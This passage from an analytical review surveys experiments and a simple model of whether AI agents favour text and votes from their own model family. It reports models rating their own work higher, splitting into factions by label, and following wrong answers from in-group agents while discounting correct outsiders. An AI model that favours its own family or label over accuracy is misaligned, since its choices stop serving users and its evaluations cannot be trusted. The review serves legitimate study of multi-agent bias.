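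They also relied more on passages written by themselves or other models in their family. When Żatuchin applied the same diagonal comparison to these results, the true assignment of readers to writers gave the largest premium of all 24 possible assignments. The middle column below shows the averages, converted to shares, for questions that only Wikipedia answered correctly. The last column shows a similar calculation for a smaller set of questions, which helps explain the pattern.

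| Writer of the model's passage | Reader relied on it, all questions | Reader relied on it, its own prior answers removed |
|---|---|---|
| The reader itself | 80% | 79% |
| A relative | 78% | 77% |
| An unrelated model | 70% | 72% |

(The shares leave out answers that matched neither passage.)

A relative's passage thus had an advantage of about 8 points over an unrelated model's, nearly as large as the advantage of the reader's own. This fits the conjecture, but shared beliefs could produce the same pattern. One question was what the Allies in the First World War called the German defences known as the Siegfried Line. The Wikipedia passage gives the right answer, the Hindenburg Line, but a model wrote about the Westwall, which Germany built in the 1930s. A reader that also confused the two lines would find the model's passage convincing, and models that share training data are likely to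 share such confusions.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by asking each reader the questions without any passages, then removing every question where its answer matched either passage. Readers still strongly preferred model-written passages to Wikipedia's, so prior belief isn't the main cause of that general preference. But the advantage of passages from related models over those from unrelated models fell from about 8 points to about 5. Prior belief may also explain some of the remaining advantage, because the filter checks only a reader's first answer, and a passage might still match its second guess.

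Some of the difference may also come from the questions, because each pairing of reader and writer had its own set, with 668 to 1,627 questions before the filter. The advantage varied by reader. After the filter, both Llama models clearly relied more on each other's passages than on GPT's, but GPT-3.5 relied on Llama's passages about as often as on GPT-4's.

### When every writer has the same facts

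In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase 2,000 human-written passages without changing the facts, which removed most differences in content. Both models then rated passages and answered questions using pairs of them.

When asked to rate quality, GPT-3.5 and Llama both scored the paraphrases above the human-written originals. Both also rated Llama's paraphrases slightly higher than GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 gave Llama's paraphrases 4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for its own, on one of the two sets of questions, and 4.13 compared with 4.06 on the other. Llama preferred its own paraphrases by a smaller margin.

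When the instructions asked how well a passage answered a question, GPT-3.5's preference for its own paraphrases over human text almost disappeared. Llama's preference weakened on one set of questions but grew on the other, where it rated its own paraphrases 0.56 points above the human originals. It also rated GPT's paraphrases 0.44 points above the originals, so little of its preference was specific to its own writing.

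In the reading test, order affected the models' choices more than who wrote the passages. When both passages were true or both were false, the models relied on their own 41% to 59% of the time, depending on the competing passage and the set of questions. They relied on whichever passage came first 55% to 75% of the time. When a model's own passage was false and a human-written one was true, the model relied on the human one 67% to 81% of the time.

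Chen, Jin and colleagues found almost no self-preference, whereas Tan and colleagues found a clear one. The two studies used similar models and overlapping sources of questions, so their results most likely differ because of how the passages were produced. A model that paraphrases a given text supplies only the wording, while a model that writes from memory also supplies the factual claims, including any errors that other models in its family might share.

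### What models like in common

The two studies of passages suggest that different models may prefer the same text partly because it closely resembles the question. Tan and colleagues found that model-written passages resembled the question more closely than Wikipedia passages did, and that the models reading them relied on them more as this difference grew. When Chen, Jin and colleagues had models write passages directly from a question and its answer, GPT-3.5 relied on these passages 86% of the time on one set of questions and 75% on the other. Llama showed no consistent preference for them, and the test used only 100 passages.

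How much a model relies on a passage also depends on whether the passage is complete. Search systems often cut articles into blocks of about 100 words, which can start or stop mid-sentence. When Tan and colleagues cut model-written passages this way, the larger Llama model's reliance on them fell from 80% to 61%. A complete note that directly answers the reader's question would have an advantage with any of these readers, whoever wrote it.

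A similar pattern appears when agents choose software tools. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models ten groups of five online services. All five services in a group could do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, so an unbiased model would have used each one 20% of the time. Between 25% and 37% of each model's choices would have had to change to match that even split.

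Agents constantly choose between services, and Blankenstein and colleagues found that five models from competing developers (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B) mostly favoured the same ones. The best predictor of a service's success was how closely its description matched the user's request, although this left much of the variation unexplained. The study didn't examine who had written the descriptions, so it can't show whether models favour text from their own family. The models may share preferences partly because they were trained on similar public text. Extra training on text full of references to one service strengthened a small Qwen model's preference for that service.

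Żatuchin, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) worked out rules for what makes AI search engines prefer one web page over another, and found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79% to 84% of them. Rules specific to one engine added only 1% to 8%. A count of shared rules doesn't show how much each rule matters, but the result suggests that rewriting a page so that Claude prefers it will usually make GPT and Gemini prefer it too.

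### Which kind of text agents exchange

The premium seems to be larger when the writer supplies more of the content. It was close to zero when models described products from a list of features, wrote abstracts of a given paper or paraphrased a passage. It was larger when they answered open-ended requests, gave medical advice or wrote passages from memory. Within the experiment by Laurito and colleagues, the largest premium came from films, the only items that models had to describe from memory. That could be a coincidence, since the film results were the noisiest. No experiment has varied this factor alone, for example by having the same models write notes both from supplied facts and from their own investigation.

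If the explanation is right, much of the family premium comes from agreement about content, and less of it from wording. The conjecture could still hold for advice and habits of reasoning, but it would be weaker for phrasing and layout.

Some of the text agents exchange, such as error reports, tool descriptions and records of what a program returned, resembles the product descriptions, because the facts are fixed and only the wording varies. For this text, the best estimate is a split of about 51 to 49 in favour of the reader's own model, and there is no good evidence that readers prefer text from related models. Plans, reviews and recommendations are closer to open-ended answers, so the earlier estimate of 55 to 45 in favour of related models remains reasonable. The two Stripe notes fall in between, because both must report that the error appears in the body of the message, but each writer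 decides what to recommend and which details to leave out.

Open-ended text probably matters more for the conjecture, because agents can seldom test it soon. But for either kind of text, tastes shared across model families could easily outweigh the family premium. If Claude's notes became more common in a store, the first check should be how often GPT agents chose them. If GPT agents chose them as often as Claude agents did, the notes would be spreading because models in general preferred them, and replacing half of the Claude agents with GPT agents would not slow their spread.

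## What happens when agents are told each other's model family

In most of the experiments so far, readers did not know who wrote a text, but agents in real systems often do. Developers who combine models from several companies may name each agent's model in its instructions, username or message headers. If the two Stripe notes were tagged "Claude" and "GPT", a Claude agent might choose the Claude note because of its tag, even if it had no preference for Claude's style.

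A preference for notes tagged as Claude's could still spread Claude's style, because copying a note also copies its style. But the advantage would come from the tag, so a GPT note with a false Claude tag would gain just as much, and a Claude note that lost its tag would gain nothing.

### Groups that split along their labels

Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested what family labels do to agents that have to cooperate. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents ran on up to five families of openly available models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron and Zhipu's GLM. They played two games:

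- In Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader every round. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three-quarters of the votes within 20 rounds.
- In Exclusion, each agent votes to remove another agent, who leaves if about two-thirds of the group agree. The group succeeds if it shrinks to a set size in time.

Each round, every agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice, and sees only what others send it. The group wins or loses together, so no agent gains by helping its own family.

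The researchers ran four versions of the experiment, 50 times each, changing only the labels. Agents saw everyone's true family, shuffled family names that were wrong for every agent, a colour in place of each family name, or no labels.

To find out whether a group had split, the researchers built a network of agreement among the agents. If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 4 in five rounds, and agent 4 casts the same vote in the round after three of them, the link from agent 1 to agent 4 counts three matches. A standard algorithm sorted the agents into clusters with many matches inside them and few between them. A score measured how closely these clusters matched the labels. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and close to 0 if they match no better than chance. The researchers counted a group as split only if agreement was also reliably stronger within labels than between them.

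| What agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True families | Labels | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled families | Labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled families | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Labels | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

Agents split into clusters along the labels in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names, but did not split along true families in any of the 12 experiments without labels. Under shuffled names, the clusters clearly matched true families in only two experiments, both with nine agents in families of unequal size. In those two experiments, giving every agent a false label forces all the members of one family to share a label, so grouping agents by label overlaps with grouping them by true family.

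Colours worked too, so the reputation of names like GPT or Qwen can't be the main cause. In Exclusion, the groups split even more sharply by colour than by family name.

The agents' messages show how some of this happened. With true labels, about 60% of messages in Leader Election named a family or company. In one game with shuffled labels, a Qwen model that had been told it was GPT argued that supporting a Qwen candidate would weaken GPT's influence, and switched its vote to another agent labelled GPT. The models had little ability to notice such errors. When asked directly which family they belonged to, they named the right one only 35% of the time without a label, and repeated a false label 78% of the time.

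Exclusion may exaggerate the effect because it ends when only as many agents remain as there are in the smallest family. This makes keeping one family and removing the rest an obvious plan. Leader Election has no such rule, and its splits were weaker but still clear.

Labels also made the groups less successful. On average, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds and produced 55% more text, including private reasoning, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. That average leaves out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was too hard for almost every group. The drop in success rate ranged from 4 points in Leader Election with nine agents to 32.5 points in Exclusion with twelve, where it fell from 82.5% to 50%.

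In a third task, Del Giudice and colleagues had the agents discuss a difficult science question from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark while electing a leader, whose answer became the group's answer. Labels again split the groups, and accuracy fell from 82% to 75% with nine agents and from 72% to 64% with twelve. Some groups chose a leader with the wrong answer, and others failed to choose one in time.

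In one example, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent whose answer was wrong, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. In the next round, after two Qwen agents had sent it the wrong answer, it adopted that answer. The group then elected the agent it had backed. The researchers picked out this single case, and the agent also worked through the question again before changing its answer. In another of their examples, an agent backed a candidate because they had the same model-family label, but kept its own answer.

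### What the groups without labels reveal

The runs without labels test the conjecture more directly. Models from the same family read each other's messages and could choose whom to write to and whom to follow. If familiar phrasing or similar judgment led them to group together, the clusters should have matched the true families at least a little.

The model families differed in style, but this had little or no effect on the alliances. Del Giudice and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the other agents' messages, and it was higher for messages from the model's own family, with or without labels. The difference was at most 0.07 in log probability per character, which makes a word of average length up to about 1.5 times as probable when it comes from the same family.

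A similar test measured how much probability each agent gave to the other agents' votes just before it cast its own. Without labels, agents gave similar probabilities to votes from their own family and from other families. With true labels, they gave more to the votes of agents with their own label. When the labels were shuffled, this preference followed the labels. Even without labels, GPT-OSS agents slightly favored each other's votes in Leader Election, but this exception disappeared when another family replaced Gemma in the group.

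Another apparent family preference also disappeared when all the models used the same settings for how much their output varies. In Leader Election with twelve unlabelled agents from equally large families, agreement was 1.16 times as strong between agents from the same family as between other agents when the models' settings differed. With the same settings, the ratio fell to 0.99, with a margin of error of about 0.12. The earlier estimate of a 55-to-45 preference for relatives' text would give a ratio of about 1.2 if it carried over fully to votes, so a preference of that size seems not to have affected the votes here.

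The effect may still exist for other kinds of text. The messages were often only a sentence or two, which left little room for a distinctive style or line of reasoning. The models were mid-sized, and larger ones are much better at recognising the styles of the biggest developers. Most importantly, the agents voted for each other and never had to choose between two plans, store one or pass it on. The result is good evidence that family resemblance alone doesn't create factions, but only weak evidence about which of two equally good notes an agent would keep.

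### Wrong answers from relatives and outsiders

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, removed writing style from the test. Twelve Llama, Gemma and Qwen models first answered multiple-choice questions alone. The researchers kept the questions each model got right, then asked it those questions again after showing it the answers of seven scripted participants, who all picked the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. Only the participants' labels changed.

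The table shows how often models abandoned their correct answer for the group's wrong one. Without any labels, they did so 13.3% of the time.

| Kind of label | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Models followed a wrong majority 16.4% of the time when it was labelled as their own family and 6.9% of the time when it was labelled as another family, against a baseline of 13.3%. Most of the gap came from models following other families less. The rise for their own family could be due to chance, although ten of the twelve models moved in that direction and the rise became clear when the researchers left out one small Llama model that behaved unusually. The fall for other families was clear with or without that model.

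The other family was always GPT, so these figures don't show whether models distrust outsiders in general or GPT in particular. The results with colour labels suggest that they distrust outsiders in general, because models distrusted a group called Green even more, and Green has no reputation.

Models were more likely to follow a wrong majority from their own group when an outsider gave the right answer. Averaged over the three kinds of label, they followed the majority 21.4% of the time when one of the seven was a correct dissenter from the other group, and 16.7% of the time without that dissenter. A dissenter from the model's own group made no difference. If agents treated shared notes this way, a GPT agent that correctly pointed out an error in several Claude notes could make Claude readers more likely to accept the error.

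Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these effects. Averaged over the three kinds of label, they followed wrong majorities from their own group 8.1% of the time and from the other group 5.6%. Neither figure differed clearly from the 6.7% without labels, and the outsider's correction no longer backfired.

But in the experiments by Del Giudice and colleagues, agents often reasoned at length and their groups still split. Reasoning can help an agent answer a factual question, but it can't settle a choice between equally suitable leaders, so the agent may well use the label to decide. The same applies when an agent has to choose between two notes that look equally good.

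### Labelling text as the reader's own

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a more personal label on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To keep writing style out of the experiment, they had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style. Each model did this 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

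The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Two of the ten gave nearly everything the same one or two scores, so the researchers excluded them. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the other eight showed no self-preference on average. Because the selections were choices of content, this counts somewhat against the idea that models favour their own text mainly because they agree with what it says. But preferring certain story ingredients is different from believing that a program should be fixed a certain way, and the judges varied widely around the average.

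Labels changed the ratings considerably. The researchers took pairs of selections that a judge had rated almost equally, one its own and one by another model, and presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own, and which model had actually made it didn't matter. All ten judges showed this effect, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labelled as another's.

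When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised overall scores by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and slightly lowered feasibility scores. Neither test used family labels, so they don't show how Claude would treat a note labelled as coming from another Claude model. A label may also need to be explicit to have an effect. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, seeing the models' names made little difference to how much judges favoured their own answers, perhaps because a model doesn't always take its product name to refer to itself.

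In debates, labels push the other way. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The prompt marked one answer as the agent's own and the other as another agent's. When the two differed, the researchers recorded how often the agent switched to the other's answer and how often it kept its own. In their model, the gap between these two rates is:

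Δ = [(α_peer − α_own) + (w_peer − w_own)] / A

Here α_peer and α_own are the strengths of the agent's prior belief in each answer, w_peer and w_own are the weights it gives each answer based on who gave it, and A is the total of its beliefs after the exchange. Since all the agents are copies, the differences in belief should cancel on average, so any gap that disappears when the researchers remove the labels must come from the weights.

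In 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the labels made agents lean towards the other agent's answer. When the largest Qwen model disagreed with the other agent on medical questions, it switched to the other agent's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without labels, it chose almost evenly between the two answers, 51% to 49%.

So labelling text as an agent's own can raise the rating the agent gives it and still make the agent more willing to abandon it. The debate prompt may have encouraged switching, because it asked agents to consider the others' opinions and update their answer. Agents do not always favour text labelled as their own, and the effect of a family label may also depend on the task.

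### When favouritism has a price

In most of these experiments, a model gives up nothing by favouring its own group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether agents still favour their group when they have to give something up to do so. Agents from two arbitrarily named groups divided ten points between a member of their own group and a member of the other. In one version they could not keep any points, and in the other they could keep points for themselves.

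When agents could not keep points for themselves, a label alone led many models to give their own group far more points. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a substantial effect, the median gap was about 6 points, and it fell to about 2 when agents could keep points. The newest models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, showed almost no label effect in either version.

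This is a reason not to apply the results from mid-sized open models directly to current leading ones. But a model that doesn't favour its own group at first may start to after seeing others do so. After reading a record of ten rounds in which each group had favoured its own members, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured their own group by 5.6 and 5.7 points, and Opus 5.5 by only 0.8. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, the favouritism almost vanished in every model. Chen concludes that agents mostly copy the group behaviour they have observed. In a shared store of notes, a visible history of Claude agents endorsing Claude notes could therefore matter more than the tags.

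The two situations also differ in what an agent gives up by its choice. An agent loses nothing by choosing one of two equally good notes, and that choice resembles the version with the larger label effect.

### Hiding the labels

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that agents see only what they need for the task, such as another agent's skills, and not which company's model it runs on. They say the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the agents, can keep a record of each agent's model without showing it to the other agents. That record makes it possible to trace a wrong or malicious note to the model that wrote it, and operators also need it to assign work and fix faults.

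Hiding the company's name is not enough if another shared tag replaces it, since agents also split into groups by colour. Individual names seem much safer, as no factions formed in the runs where agents had names such as "agent_3" but no family labels. Individual names also let agents remember who has been helpful. When Chen compared how agents treated a stingy member of their own group and a generous outsider, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider.

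Removing a label may deprive agents of useful information if the label reflects real expertise. Choi and colleagues tested this by giving some agents the role of a doctor in debates about medical questions. Removing the labels reduced agreement with the "doctor" and with a general assistant by one third each. But the two were equally accurate, so the "doctor" label did not reflect greater expertise. Removing the labels also left the accuracy of the debates largely unchanged, which suggests that it makes agents fairer to one another without making them better at the task.

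Knowing that another agent is similar can even help agents cooperate. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Six of nine models always betrayed a partner described as 0% similar and always cooperated with one described as 100% similar. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed its partner regardless of the score. Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so the scores would have to be accurate in any system that relied on them.

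Even without labels, a reader may recognise a text's style, or prefer it without recognising it. Soffer and colleagues suggest having each agent commit to its own answer before it sees anyone else's. This protects the agent's first judgment from labels and style, but it works only when the agent can form an answer by itself. An agent that searches a store of notes because it doesn't know how to fix its Stripe problem has to read the notes first.

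## How a small difference in acceptance changes what circulates

Most of the experiments described so far measure a single choice, and the family premium they find is a few percentage points or nothing. A note in a shared store passes through many choices, because each agent that reads it decides again whether to pass it on. A small advantage at each step can therefore compound. A simple model helps to work out how fast this would happen and what would stop it, though it is only an illustration and doesn't come from any published study.

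### Two families sharing a store

Suppose every agent belongs to family A or family B, and every note is in one family's style. A share q of the agents belongs to A, and a share x of the notes is in A's style. In each round, every note goes to an agent picked at random. The agent passes it on with probability b + d if the note is in its own family's style and b otherwise, where d is the same-family premium. The next round's store of notes has the same mix of styles as the notes that agents passed on.

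A's notes meet a reader from their own family with probability q, and B's notes with probability 1 − q. This gives the fitness of each:

A's notes: b + dq

B's notes: b + d(1 − q)

Each round multiplies the odds of A's text, x/(1 − x), by the ratio of the two:

R = (b + dq) / (b + d(1 − q))

Take q = 0.7, b = 0.483 and d = 0.067, which are based on the premium that Awuni and colleagues found for relatives. Suppose the store starts with 500 notes from each family. Of A's notes, 350 go to A's agents, which pass on 55% of them, and 150 go to B's agents, which pass on 48.3%, for a total of about 265 notes passed on. Agents pass on about 252 of B's notes, because only 150 of the 500 reach a relative. A's share rises from 50% to 51.3%, and R is 1.053.

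For A's share to rise from 50% to 90%, its odds must rise from 1 to 9, which takes ln 9 / ln R rounds, or about 42. A second version uses b = 0.67 and d = 0.019, based on Żatuchin's estimate of how much models favoured their own descriptions of products, papers and films. R is then 1.011, and the same rise takes about 196 rounds. The estimate is so uncertain that the true premium may be zero, in which case A's share wouldn't change.

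| Rounds | A's share with d = 0.067 | A's share with d = 0.019 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 63% | 53% |
| 42 | 90% | 62% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% |
| 196 | over 99.9% | 90% |

If the two families have equally many readers, R is exactly 1 and neither family's text gains share, however strongly each family favours its own. If A has only 30% of the readers, its text loses share as fast as it gained it before.

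With more than two families, the fitness of each family's text is b plus d times that family's share of the readers. The largest family's text therefore spreads faster than any other family's, even if that family has well under half of the readers. A majority makes the effect stronger but isn't strictly necessary for the conjecture.

The round counts are rough because b and d come from experiments in which a model chose between two texts, not from measurements of what agents forward. R depends on the ratio of d to b, so it matters how selective agents are. If they passed on only 5% of unrelated notes and the premium stayed at 6.7 points, A's text would reach 90% in about 7 rounds. The premium seems unlikely to stay that large, but choice experiments can't rule it out.

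How agents decide matters less. Suppose each agent compares two notes drawn at random and keeps one. When the notes come from different families, it keeps its own family's note 55% of the time. A's note then wins 52% of these mixed pairs (0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45), and A's share reaches 90% in about 55 rounds instead of 42.

### When the other family writes more appealing text

The model so far assumes that both families' notes appeal equally to readers in general. Suppose instead that all agents, whatever their family, are more likely to pass on B's notes, by c. B's fitness becomes b + c + d(1 − q), and A's style gains only if

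d(2q − 1) > c

With the larger premium and 70% of the readers, the left side is 0.067 × 0.4, or about 0.027. So a lead of about 2.7 percentage points in general appeal is enough for B to offset the advantage of a family with more than twice as many readers. With the smaller premium, a lead of less than one point is enough.

Differences in appeal between writers are usually much larger than that. In the product, paper and film data, the most and least appealing writers were 18 to 26 points apart. Among the four families that Awuni and colleagues tested, average support ranged from about 44% for Yi's answers to 56% for Qwen's, and even the two closest families were 3.7 points apart. To overcome a gap of 3.7 points, the less appealing family would need to make up about 78% of the readers. Yi could not overcome its 12-point gap with Qwen, because the premium adds at most 6.7 points, when every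 reader is from the writer's own family.

When A's notes are more appealing, their appeal accounts for most of their spread. With a 10-point lead in appeal, A's share rises from 50% to 90% in about 10 rounds if A makes up 70% of the readers, and in about 12 if it makes up half. The family premium decides the outcome mainly when two families write almost equally appealing text.

### When agents restate what they read

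If agents put a share m of the notes into their own words before passing them on, those notes take on the style of whichever agent restated them, and a share q of the agents writes like A. So if selection alone would raise A's share to x*, the next round's share is

x′ = (1 − m)x* + mq

Without any preference, x* equals x, and A's share of the text settles at A's share of the agents. With m = 0.2, the gap between these two shares shrinks by a fifth each round and halves in about three rounds. Even though no agent prefers A's notes, A's share of the text rises from 50% to 68% in ten rounds.

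The larger premium raises A's final share only from 70% to about 74%. A's agents would also pass on, and so restate, slightly more than their share of the notes, which adds about one more point. With the smaller premium, A's share settles near 71%. If 74% of a store read like Claude, 70 of those 74 points would reflect how many of the agents run on Claude rather than favouritism.

Preference has more influence when agents restate less. With the larger premium and 70% of the agents, the final levels are:

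| Share of notes restated | A's final share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 95% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 71% |

Restating also keeps a common style in circulation when another style is more appealing. If B's notes have a lead of 10 points and nobody restates anything, A's style dies out. If agents restate 20% of the notes, A's style settles at about 57% of the text, because most of the agents keep producing it.

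Selection may affect what a note recommends quite differently from how it affects the note's wording. An agent that rewrites a GPT note about Stripe in Claude's style may keep its advice unchanged. If the restated share were 50% for wording but 5% for advice, selection could spread a family's habitual advice much further than its phrasing. The experiments on choice and reuse are consistent with this, since the premium was larger when the writer supplied more of the content.

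To find out which process operates in a real store, researchers would need to separate notes that agents copied word for word from notes they restated. If preference has no effect, agents should copy both families' notes equally often. Field studies of copying, such as the one by De Marzo and colleagues, are better than any choice experiment for estimating the share of notes that agents restate.

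### Small stores and chance

So far the model also assumes a store so large that the effects of chance average out. For smaller stores, Riis proves an exact result when there is no preference. The proof is about words in a body of text, but the same mathematics applies to notes in a store. If k of M items are of one kind, and each round redraws some or all of the items at random, that kind eventually takes over with probability k/M and disappears with probability 1 − k/M. In a store of 100 notes, 30 of them B's, B's style has a 70% chance of eventually disappearing even though no agent disfavours it.

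The share of items replaced in each round affects how soon this happens, but not how likely it is. Riis had a simple text generator repeatedly learn from Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and replace some or all of it with its own output. After 12 rounds of full replacement, 47% of the original vocabulary survived, but only 21% of the three-word sequences. When the generator replaced a quarter of the text each time, 86% of the vocabulary and 72% of the sequences survived. A three-word sequence is lost if any of its words is lost, and it can also disappear when all three survive. A style based on characteristic phrases is therefore lost more easily than one based on favourite words.

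A preference tilts the odds. If a store starts evenly divided, keeps n notes and replaces them all each round, a standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance that A's style takes over:

chance ≈ 1 / (1 + R⁻ⁿ)

| Notes kept | R = 1.053 | R = 1.011 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 53% |
| 100 | 99% | 75% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Preference begins to outweigh chance once a store holds around 1/ln R notes, which is about 19 for the larger premium and 89 for the smaller. In the Stripe example, the team's memory file has room for only one note, and if the team draws it from an evenly divided store, A's chance is 51.3%, which is close to even. By the same kind of approximation, a store of ten notes would be all in one style after about 14 rounds on average, even without any preference. A small store in which every note reads like Claude's is therefore very weak evidence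 of favouritism, and researchers would have to compare many such stores to detect it.

Experiments with language models show the same shift from luck to bias as groups grow. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) had GPT-4o agents agree on a name for an object. In each step, one agent named the object, and another randomly chosen agent added that name to its memory. No name was correct, and agents weren't rewarded for agreeing. When the choice was between "Dog" and "Cat", groups of 8 settled on different names in different runs, but groups of 800 settled on "Cat" every time because the agents had a weak bias towards it.

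Tanaka explains the small groups' behaviour by the difference between what an agent believes and what it sends. An agent that is evenly torn between two names still has to send one of them, and the receiver treats that arbitrary choice as evidence. If agents could send their full probabilities instead, a group that started evenly torn would stay that way. The theory gives the size at which a bias starts to outweigh chance:

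N ≈ α / (s|h|)

Here α is how far an agent moves towards each message it receives, s is the number of names in a message, and h is the bias, the natural logarithm of the change in odds. Agents that adjust slowly or receive several names at once average out more of the noise, so a weak bias can decide the outcome in a smaller group. Luck should matter more in a store whose readers look at only the top search result than in one whose readers compare ten.

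Tanaka's experiments supported the predicted effect of group size in both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. But each group ran on a single model and exchanged single words, so the experiments don't test whether agents accept text from their own model family more readily than other text.

In a real store, chance would rarely eliminate a family's style for good. As long as some of B's agents remain, they would bring their style back by restating A's notes or adding new ones. In Riis's simplest model, by contrast, a word that has vanished cannot return.

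### How agent use divides among families

The 70% share for the largest family is an assumption. In recent counts, the largest family's share ranges from a third to over three-quarters, and which family is largest differs between counts.

According to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report by an investor in Anthropic, 55% of what companies spend on direct access to models goes to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. Shares of spending differ from shares of use because models differ in price. Menlo Ventures found that openly available models accounted for 19% of use but 4% of spending.

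The most lopsided figures come from programming. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the last full week of October, Anthropic's Claude Code marked about 1.6 million of them as its work and OpenAI's Codex about 318,000. Claude Code had about 77% of the total for the six agents listed. Part of this lead comes from labelling, since Claude Code labels its pull requests by default, while Codex leaves no public mark when programmers run it from the command line. The count also excludes private projects, and it doesn't measure q, which is about who reads rather than who writes.

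A survey of companies gives a different order. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that 33% of 162 companies named OpenAI's platform as their main platform for building agents, 24% named Google's and 11% Anthropic's. The respondents chose to take part, and many were mid-sized companies outside the technology industry. The leader also changed between survey waves as the sample changed, from Microsoft in spring to Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. But Marshall points out that spending data have gaps too, because large companies often buy models through cloud providers, which some of the best-known spending indexes don't cover.

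If shares of readers matched the spending shares, the larger premium would give Claude's text 1.032 times the fitness of GPT's, and the ratio of Claude's text to GPT's would grow ninefold in about 70 rounds. If they matched the survey shares instead, OpenAI's lead over Google would give its text only 1.012 times the fitness of Google's, and ninefold growth would take about 183 rounds.

These totals don't directly give the q of a particular store, which depends on the agents that read it. For example, a store read only by HubSpot's agents has only GPT readers. R would then be 1.139, and GPT text would go from 50% to 90% in about 17 rounds. If half of all companies used only Claude and half used only GPT, each company's store could fill up with text from the model family it uses while the overall balance stayed even.

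Many companies buy from more than one developer. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data on payments by US businesses through the finance company Ramp. In October, 44.8% of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid at least one AI company. So at least 28.6% paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is about half of those that paid for AI.

A company can pay two developers without their models reading each other's text. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on mixing models within a system. It surveyed people running 86 agent systems in use or on trial in 2025, and 59% of the systems used more than one model. Of 20 teams interviewed separately, half combined models. Some sent simple subtasks to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and others added models for speech or chemistry. At least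 one team kept an old model running because a newer one would have broken its prompts and tests.

Several of these reasons lead to mixing models from one family, such as a large and a small Claude or two generations of GPT, so we can't infer from the 59% how many systems mix families. If models favour text from their own family nearly as much as they favour their own text, a system with three GPT models is hardly more balanced than one with a single GPT model. Pan and colleagues also found that 92.5% of the systems mainly served people, so few were built to write for other agents.

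Text crosses between products in programming. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) examined 519 pull requests in which the code-review agent CodeRabbit fixed problems automatically. Of these, 81 (16%) followed work credited to other agents, including Claude, Codex and Google's Jules. However, fixing another agent's code isn't the same as deciding to spread it.

### Whether one family leads for long enough

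How long a round lasts depends on the store. If agents replace its notes weekly, 42 rounds take almost ten months and 196 take nearly four years. If they replace them daily, 42 rounds take six weeks and 196 take about six and a half months.

Agents now process far more text than they did a year ago, which could make rounds shorter. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, studied OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of models and handles about 2% of the world's AI text. They counted text as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to a software tool. Agentic text rose from 8.5% of the total in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later, and its volume grew about 200-fold. Much of this text is code, commands and files that no other agent will read, so the number of rounds has probably grown much less than the volume.

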